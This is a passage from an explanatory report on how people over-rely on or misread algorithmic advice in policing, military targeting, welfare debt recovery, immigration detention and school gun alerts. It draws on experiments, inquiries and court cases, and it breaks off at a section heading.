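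Thames Valley Police in England matched Alvi Choudhury to a still of a burglar in Milton Keynes and asked Hampshire Police to arrest him in Southampton, about 100 miles away. He spent nearly ten hours in custody, until the officers who came to interview him saw that he wasn't the man in the picture. This account comes from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Iain Gould, the solicitor suing the police on Choudhury's behalf. He had no convictions, but the police had a photograph of him to match against the still because they had wrongly arrested him once before.

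Gould also cites Home Office figures from December 2025 in which the software's false-positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. He believes the officers who reviewed the match saw little more than another Asian man. If so, they had the same difficulty as the software in telling Asian men apart. Howard and colleagues note that people are generally worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have less experience of, so human review may be least useful for some of the people the software most often misidentifies.

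### Counting the wrongful arrests

Published counts of wrongful arrests based on face recognition matches in the United States differ. The Washington Post reported eight known cases in January 2025. A page from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia lists more than a dozen. In September 2026, Attack of the Fanboy quoted Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, as saying there were at least 16.

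Much of the difference comes from when the counts were made. Three of the people on the ACLU's list (Trevis Williams, Lipps and Beau Burgess) hadn't yet been arrested when the Post published its count. Cases can also take a long time to surface. Dillon, for example, didn't sue until June 2026, nearly two years after his arrest. The totals also depend on what is being counted. A count of false matches would leave Nick out, because the software found the right face, but a count of innocent people arrested because of a match would include him.

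These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody has published a reliable total of arrests made on face recognition matches. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,600 arrests, but 0.01% of 160,000. Sixteen is also a minimum, because an innocent person may plead guilty or have the charges dropped without learning that software was involved. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

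### Face scans by immigration officers

American immigration officers also use face recognition. By June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had agreed to contracts worth at least $3.6 million with Clearview, according to a 404 Media report that Reason cites. Officers also have an app, Mobile Fortify, that lets them point a phone at someone in the street and look up the person's name and immigration status.

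Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match on the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that, by their account, an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. This is a political opponent's version of what officials told him, and it doesn't establish what ICE teaches its officers. If it is accurate, though, it is the reverse of the rule in Florida. An officer who had a face match and a birth certificate that contradicted it would have permission to stop thinking about the certificate. (A birth certificate has no photograph, so she could reasonably wonder whether it belonged to the person holding it. That is a reason to make further enquiries.)

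### The case for the technology

Most of these failures involve searches for a face in a large database. Police in Britain also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and nearby officers respond to alerts. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from it in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. When targets are rare, an aid that is 95% accurate produces far more false flags than correct ones, but one false alert per 300,000 faces mostly avoids that problem. Officers are also face to face with the person and can ask for identification before making an arrest. These are the force's own figures, and they don't apply to searches that compare a blurred still with 40 million photos. But they show that the way police use face recognition greatly affects how often it implicates innocent people.

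Many police officials blame the wrongful arrests on bad police work. Detroit's chief, James White, said this about Woodruff's arrest, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's database, calls such failures "a people problem". The cases offer considerable support for this view. Calling Lipps's bank or requesting Cook's account details would probably have prevented an arrest, and neither required technical knowledge. Police also arrested the wrong people long before they had this software, often because a witness picked the wrong face.

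Still, the software changed the work these officers had to do. Without it, a detective in Fargo would have had no reason to suspect a woman in Tennessee who had no known connection to the city. The suspects it supplies may share nothing with the culprit except a similar face, which is what the detective, the witness and the judge are then most likely to look at. The experiments also indicate that people accept a weaker resemblance when a match has been suggested, even if they are paying attention. Blaming detectives for believing a match is unlikely to stop new detectives from believing the next one unless the police force also requires evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

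## Machine advice in decisions to kill

A soldier using a targeting system is in much the same position as a detective with a face match, except that she may have only seconds to check the system's advice and cannot undo a mistaken killing. Researchers can't reasonably plant wrong targets in a real operation, so the controlled evidence comes from simulations, mostly with students and officer cadets. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, most participants abandoned their own judgement to follow advice that was no better than chance, while in another, advice of about the same quality had no measurable effect.

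### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 people at a university played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One place then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

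The robot's advice was random. Participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases when it disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Their initial identifications were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final ones were right. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed 67.3% of the identifications the robot disputed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

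The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance made little difference, since a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box changed nearly as many answers as a talking humanoid. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often, so they were probably trusting its competence and not just obeying it.

It is less clear that the participants were foolish. A participant who believes that the robot is more accurate than she is has good reason to defer to it, as an officer does with a more accurate aid. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty. But even a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a participant who was right 72% of the time in about four of the 12 rounds, compared with six in the study.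 Nobody told her which of them had been right. Her mistake would be to assume, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task.

Many of those who gave way were not convinced. Their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before they changed their answers and 48 afterwards. Those who kept their answers had started at 66. People were more willing to change from "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round, so some may have been looking for a reason not to fire.

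### West Point cadets and the public

A newer experiment gives a more reassuring picture of soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, with 702 members of the public from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier aircraft study, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the five easier rounds, they could check the recommendation against a guide.

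Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate how often both groups followed the advice when it was wrong. The cadets' figure is 20 cases out of 516 trials, which seem to be all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The paper's regression uses only the trials with wrong advice, about half as many, and its estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

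Even those rates probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because they include people who had already answered wrongly and had no reason to change when the AI agreed. If participants began with the accuracy they had shown in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice changed roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

The same problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion, which seem to show that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so this would mean that people rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations. The paper appears to count every unchanged answer as a rejection, including answers that were already right and agreed with the AI. The 45% is poor evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

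The difference between cadets and the public is real but hard to explain. Kahn and colleagues think military education may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The public's practice accuracy of 52% was close to guessing between two answers, so many of them may have been unable to do the task. The gap remains in a regression that adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a crude measure of skill.

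The public sample was also taken in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people's knowledge of AI hasn't changed much. But a student who has spent two years catching a chatbot's mistakes might treat an AI's advice differently. The cadets were mostly men, while the public sample was mostly women and came from nine countries.

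Armies should want soldiers to rely more on well-tested advisers, and the cadets did. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The public paid little attention to either fact. However, the description was misleading, because the researchers had set both advisers to be right equally often. The cadets were relying on what they were told about testing, and in a war that information may come from the people who bought the system.

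### Labels that made no difference

Australian cadets paid even less attention to a machine. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked them to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun to protect colleagues 500 metres away. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. They clicked to shoot, or let the clip end. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and half of the labels were wrong.

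The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the 54 cadets who saw the clips. The researchers suspected the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tried again with 27 other cadets. The labels again had no significant effect, although more cadets said they had been influenced. With so few people, these results don't rule out an effect. For one blurred scene, the researchers' model estimated that removing a wrong label reduced the chance of a correct decision from 87% to 70%. Even this large change, in an implausible direction, was not significant.

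Correct labels also did not significantly improve the cadets' own decisions. In the clear version, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when he held a camera with an unusual shape. About two-thirds of the cadets would have shot the man with the camera.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' figures suggest that the cadets shot too readily, although the paper concludes that they hesitated to shoot. It reports that cadets were right 69% of the time in one category and 96% in the other. These seem to be the percentages of shots and of decisions to hold fire, respectively, that were correct. If so, the cadets fired in about two-thirds of the clear clips, although only about half showed an armed person. Better use of the correct labels would have prevented some of those shootings.

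### Why the experiments disagree

The advice was right about half the time in all three experiments, so its quality can't explain the different results. But the experiments differed a good deal in what participants could find out about the advice.

| Experiment | Could they check the advice? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the marked pictures had gone | People changed 58% and 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
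| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Yes, against a guide, within seconds | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, and the public 18% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, by watching the person | No significant effect |

Participants who could check the advice mostly kept to their own judgement. Checking also helped them decide how far to trust later labels, because they could see when a label was wrong. Many of the Australian cadets said that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Participants in Holbrook's study could not catch the robot in a mistake, so they kept trusting it throughout.

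Difficulty also matters, perhaps mainly because it makes the advice harder to check. The blurred clips were more difficult than the clear ones, but the labels still had no significant effect, possibly because the cadets had plenty of time to watch how the person moved. This explanation fits the three experiments, but they also differed in their participants, their stakes and how the advice was presented. To test it, researchers would have to give the same people the same advice and change only whether they could check it.

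If the explanation is right, the West Point result applies best to targets in plain view, such as a tank. When software identifies a man as a member of an armed group based on whom he calls, an analyst cannot confirm this by looking at him. She is closer to the people who had to rely on the robot's advice.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

Some decisions to kill have no answer that can be checked, because the facts are clear and the question is whose lives to put first. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre. A robot advised 41 of them and a human advised 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would mean six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would mean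 four million.

The adviser first recommended keeping total deaths down, which meant letting more civilians die, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The same adviser then recommended keeping civilian deaths down instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their choice after the robot's first recommendation and 10 of 21 after the human's.

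The experiment can't establish that these cadets will do whatever the last adviser says. No group chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked repeatedly. The second recommendation was always to protect civilians, which most cadets had leaned towards at the start, and 16 of the 30 went back to their first answer. Very few said they chose as they did because they were following the adviser. Even so, half the cadets moved towards letting more civilians die after a single recommendation, which should worry anyone who expects an officer's moral views to act as a check on a machine's advice.

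A Belgian team has studied smaller decisions of the same kind. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) designed a task in which cadets played drone operators and saw a grid showing allies and sometimes an enemy. Five allies would die if the cadets left the enemy alone, but an attack could kill allies who were too close. Later versions added risks to civilians and buildings. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets did a version of the task alone, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible with either AI than alone.

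The team expected time pressure to make this worse. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had 15 or four seconds to decide. They attacked in about 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the difficult ones. The paper reports no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often they attacked. But if the AI recommended attacking in some cases and holding fire in others, they could have followed its advice every time without changing the total number of attacks. The paper does not report how often they agreed with the AI.

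Participants felt slightly less responsible with the AI, averaging 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. They also felt slightly less responsible when given four seconds rather than 15. They still felt largely responsible, so these results don't support the claim that soldiers with an AI adviser stop thinking of the decision as theirs.

### Patriot and Vincennes

The usual combat examples are two older cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people aboard. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide, and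 they fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

The crew who fired on the Tornado believed a machine that was wrong, but they were doing what their superiors had prepared them to do, so automation bias alone does not explain the error. The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their procedures. The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the battery lacked its normal communications, and the crew's training had not covered how to recognise a false alarm. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

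The policy had some justification. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, apparently with success, and a crew that hesitates over a real missile may have no second chance. However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000, a rate chosen for illustration, it would have produced about eight false missiles, almost as many as the real ones. A policy suited to heavy missile attack was dangerous with so many friendly aircraft flying, and only commanders could change it.

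The second case involves the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion.

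The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a different account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew had to identify it. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had been warned to expect Iranian fighters. One operator reported a military code, and others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The inquiry attributed these mistaken reports largely to stress and to people unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The large displays did not show altitude, so the captain relied on his crew's reports.

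The crew of the *Vincennes* misread the data or repeated someone else's misreading. This is closer to selective adherence than to aversion, because nobody seems to have rejected a correct machine verdict. A system that labeled the plane a civilian airliner might have saved the flight, if the crew had believed it. The command had also chosen which error to risk. After an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* in 1987, the Navy made it clear to captains in the Gulf that they should not wait for an attacker to fire first.

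### Lavender and the 20-second check

The main difficulty in judging Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza, is deciding whether the operator or the commander was at fault for a wrong strike. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army had checked a sample, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the underlying evidence.

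If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target is a man would remove only the women among them. An officer who did only this check would approve the same men whether or not she trusted the software, so training her to resist automation bias would not change her decisions. The officers also said that their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, so the problem is obedience as much as belief in the software.

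The Israeli army denied most of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

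Outsiders can't settle this without the files on individual strikes, which would show what each analyst looked at and for how long. The army has an interest in denying the story, and six anonymous officers may not be typical. But according to both the officers and Kahn and colleagues, the number of innocent people on the list depended heavily on a decision by the analysts' superiors.

A commander who lowers the threshold for flagging someone can cause more deaths than a careless analyst. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and analysts catch 80% of the errors. Ten innocent people remain on the list. The commander then lowers the threshold to get more targets, and the system flags 2,000 people, 400 of them wrongly. Equally careful analysts will leave 80 innocent people on the list. An investigator who looked only at the analysts' work would find that they still caught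 80% of the errors.

### Maven and the time to check

Commanders also decide how fast the work goes. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and identify targets, combines image recognition with other intelligence and presents the results to staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that an army unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell with over 2,000 supporting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that American forces relied on Maven in the war with Iran. Information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

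Those figures measure speed. Kahn and colleagues give none for civilian deaths or for how many of Maven's suggestions people rejected, so we cannot yet tell from the war whether the faster process was more or less accurate. Much of the work that disappeared may have been copying and forwarding information, which did not protect civilians. Faster information could even give commanders more time for checking, if they used the time that way.

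Whether human reviewers can properly check a machine's targets depends on how much time they have for each one. If a system nominates 1,000 targets a day and five reviewers are always on duty, they have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes per target. That may be enough for a missile launcher in an empty field. But if 200 of the targets are houses, and finding out who lives in a house takes an hour, checking the houses would take 12,000 minutes. The law of war requires an attacker to verify targets, but these reviewers couldn't verify every house even if they ignored the other 800 nominations. If they spent only 20 seconds on each target, they could approve 21,600 a day.

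A reviewer in this position may look complacent when she is only short of time. One way to tell is to compare reviewers with the same workload and instructions. If some catch many more errors than others, individual judgement or effort probably matters. If nearly all miss the same errors, but catch them when the number of targets falls, the commander set the pace too high. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of such instructions with teams in a laboratory. Experiments so far have tested people one at a time, with no superior asking for more targets.

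## Agencies in which no one asks whether the instruction is lawful

A large agency can act unlawfully for years even if nobody in it trusts a machine too much or obeys an order against their own judgement. Lawyers, managers, programmers and front-line staff each handle part of the work, and the person who knows the law is rarely the one who sends the letter or signs the form. Official inquiries have reconstructed several such cases from e-mails and testimony. These inquiries reveal more about organisations than experiments on individuals do, although hindsight can distort their findings.

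### Legal advice that stayed in one department

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took the tax office's figure for the whole year, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would be recorded as earning A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. She would appear to have earned A$13,000 while telling the government that she earned nothing. The average is calculated correctly, but it isn't evidence of what she earned while claiming benefits.

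The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy behind them. According to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, Human Services set out its plan in June 2014 without identifying legislation as an obstacle. Social Services learned of the plan in October and consulted its lawyers, who said in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". A royal commission later found no evidence that Social Services gave this advice to Human Services.

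Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015, but SBS reports that it never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. The commission found, in a passage reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, that Social Services had told Human Services the plan would need a change in the law, and that the minister, Scott Morrison, knew this. The proposal for cabinet then reversed that position without explanation. Social Services had apparently shared its conclusion without the reasoning, which would have made it easier to drop from the next draft.

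Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the commission that he raised concerns in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that no one acted on the doubts he and other officials described. Also in 2017, the legal team at Social Services sought advice that would justify averaging. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that the resulting advice called averaging a "last resort", cited no statute or case, and contradicted the 2014 advice. Officials relied on it to assure the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, and the Ombudsman's report of April 2017 did not mention lawfulness. Readers of that report could reasonably have assumed that the Ombudsman had examined whether the scheme was lawful and found no problem.

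Tribunals also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Staff could comply with each ruling by correcting one person's debt without changing the scheme.

The scheme sometimes added a penalty, which was lawful only if the person had failed to report income. The commission wrote that the need for evidence of this "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia quotes. That is a fair description of the penalties but would be too kind to the scheme as a whole, because several people had considered whether averaging was lawful.

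The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government stopped basing debts solely on averaging in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all the affected debts to zero. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. By then, the Australian Public Service Commission had found that 12 current and former officials broke the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

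A sealed chapter of the commission's report, released in March 2026, referred Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission for failing to make "obvious" inquiries about the law. The anti-corruption body concluded that he had been entitled to rely on officials who told him the scheme was legal, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a strongly partisan outlet that condemns the finding. But Morrison had also heard that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Ministers have to rely on officials for most things, but a minister who is told first that a plan needs new legislation and then that it doesn't has good reason to ask why.

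### A memo that nobody passed on

In the Netherlands, an official did ask whether her office was acting lawfully, and she gave her managers the answer in writing. The tax authority's benefits office had stopped childcare payments to parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, as part of an anti-fraud operation called CAF 11. Sandra Palmen's job was to make sure that the office kept to the law. On 13 March 2017 she wrote a memo that said it had used the wrong legal grounds to stop benefits and had left some parents' objections unanswered for more than two years, according to the trade publication Nextens. She advised it to compensate the parents, as the chair of a 2022 committee debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, recalled. It did not. (In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating them.)

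The benefits office's managers discussed the memo among themselves in 2017 but seem not to have raised it with the head of the tax authority, partly because they wanted to wait for the National Ombudsman, who was investigating the same case. The country's highest administrative court had for years upheld the rule that parents who failed to document part of their costs had to repay everything, so officials who wondered whether the policy was too harsh could conclude that judges had settled the question. Palmen's managers had less excuse, because her memo summarised critical rulings by that same court.

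A committee set up to advise on the benefits system never received the memo, because its official contact did not learn of it until 9 March 2020. In the same answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said that dozens of officials had dealt with the committee. Parliament saw part of the memo in October 2020 and the rest that December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a government letter. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the state secretary agreed in 2022 that the office could have prevented much misery by doing more in March 2017.

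When several offices handle a case, each may check less because it expects the others to check. Suppose each of five offices would check whether a policy was lawful 60% of the time if it thought no other office would. If all five checked at that rate and decided independently, the chance that none of them would check is about 1% (0.4⁵). But if each assumes that another has probably checked, and so checks only 10% of the time, that chance rises to about 59% (0.9⁵). The public would be better off with a single office that knew it was the only check, because it would fail to check only 40% of the time.

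The Dutch affair only partly fits this pattern. The officials who dealt with the committee may each have assumed someone else had sent whatever mattered, or may not have known the memo existed. But the benefits managers knew about the memo, had an answer to the legal question, and chose not to act on it. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), a reconstruction by the accounting firm PwC for the government, quotes an internal comment from 2020 that the benefits office had rejected the legal coordinator's proposal to stop CAF 11.

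### When courts presume the computer is right

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon had caused some of the shortfalls. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. By October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 people with quashed convictions among the 1,002 cases it had assessed, according to Davies-Jones's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026).

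Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains. Before then, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Now the prosecutor has to prove that the record is reliable only if the defendant first produces some evidence of a fault. A subpostmaster could deny taking the money, but a thief would also deny it. She could see her own terminal but not the central system, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, held the records of known errors.

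The presumption applies in court, but it probably affected what people did long before trial. An investigator who expects the court to accept Horizon's figures has little reason to ask Fujitsu about errors. A defence lawyer who expects the same may advise an innocent client to plead guilty to a lesser charge, and the conviction then looks like further evidence that Horizon's figures are accurate.

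Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. After a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment, the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. By October 2026 Parliament had apparently still not changed the rule. One difficulty is deciding what a new rule should cover, because a text message is also a computer record, and trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every phone was working.

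### An order in the form of a missing option

Managers can change what officers do without giving them an order. Military commanders do this when they lower the threshold for flagging a target. In June 2017 the US immigration agency, ICE, did it by deleting an option from its software.

ICE uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain while their deportation cases continue. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) explains that the program combines database records with answers from an interview, and rates a person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend detention, detention with possible release on bond, referral to a supervisor, or release. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. According to a court declaration from NYCLU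 (2020), a civil liberties group, ICE removed the bond option in about February 2015, under President Obama, and the release option in about June 2017, under President Trump. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it removed "release" to align the tool with an executive order.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change on 5 June 2017. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. ICE had made the tool refer fewer cases to supervisors at the same time, and its flight-risk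 scores had changed too, so Hausman can't say how much the deleted option contributed by itself.

These officers did not simply follow the machine. While the tool could still recommend release, they overrode that recommendation well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, found a similar pattern in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to October 2016, before ICE removed the release option. Officers had to explain their disagreements in writing, and they disagreed much more often when the tool rated someone a low security risk:

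| Version of the tool | Officers disagreed with a low rating | Officers disagreed with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use around the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

(These are the figures in the paper's regression tables. A caption elsewhere in it seems to have swapped 17.8% and 20.3%.)

Politics may also have influenced the officers. The ICE officers' union endorsed Trump on 26 September 2016. In the weeks around the endorsement, officers disagreed with 26% of low ratings on average, but this rose to 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that.

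ICE dealt with the disagreement by changing the tool. In January 2014 headquarters announced edits that it hoped would reduce how often supervisors had to override recommendations. The new version put more weight on criminal records, so fewer people received a low rating. An officer who agreed with a later version's recommendation to detain someone may have been agreeing with colleagues whose objections had shaped the tool. A low override rate in 2017 is therefore weak evidence of obedience or automation bias.

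Even so, some officers had been releasing people, and the change in June 2017 halved the number of releases. An officer received one form at a time, each with a recommendation about one person, and would have had to compare hundreds of them to notice the policy. She was never given a general order to detain everyone, which she might have refused. To release someone, she had to explain why to a supervisor who was now more likely to say no.

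Whether there was such a policy matters legally. Statute requires ICE to detain some immigrants, but for others the regulations require a decision based on each person's own risk. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) argues that ICE's New York office broke this rule. The office released 19% of the people it was free to release in 2013 and 1.5% in 2018. In 2020 a federal judge provisionally ordered it to return to individual decisions.

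ICE defended the tool as only advisory. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* reports a spokesman's claims that the tool could still make recommendations about bond and could still leave the decision to an officer. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the NYCLU's declaration, or with New York's records, which contain almost no decisions to offer bond after 2015. The second is true, but ICE had also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often.

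Nobody seems to have been responsible for noticing the effect of these changes. Homeland Security Today, which summarises a report by the department's inspector general, writes that the office overseeing the tool disbanded in January 2017 and that ICE did not reassign its duties. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining. Inspectors examined 266 of those releases and found that officers had not properly justified 71% of them. Auditing releases is reasonable, since some of those released were rated a high risk to public safety. But if inspectors check only releases, officers have an incentive to follow the tool's recommendation to detain, like the constable who had to justify rejecting a flag but not accepting one.

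### A false alarm that reviewers had already cancelled

In Baltimore County, Maryland, human reviewers caught a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a system that searches school camera images for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating crisps. The system had reacted to his hand movement, not the crisp packet, according to a state inspector general's report described in The Baltimore Banner.

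The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) confirms that staff cancelled the alert. Omnilert issued it at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 three people, one of whom worked with the county police, had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

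The principal did not know about the cancellation, according to Particle's news summary *Baltimore County Leaders Call for Review After AI Gun Alert*. The school system says that administrators receive both alerts and cancellations, so the principal may have missed a message or never looked for one. Cancelling the alert stopped further action within Omnilert, but people who had already seen the alert could still act on it. By the time the principal's warning reached patrol officers, it had become a report of an armed person, which they could hardly ignore. Video reported by WMAR-2 News shows the officers letting Allen see the alert image after the search. Looking at the image on the way would have been more useful, if they had it by then.

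The county responded by promising annual training that reminds principals they receive alerts only for awareness. It could instead send principals only the alerts that reviewers have confirmed. This would delay warnings about real guns by a minute or two, which is a serious drawback, but principals who receive unconfirmed alerts will sometimes act on them.

### Whether the software was incidental

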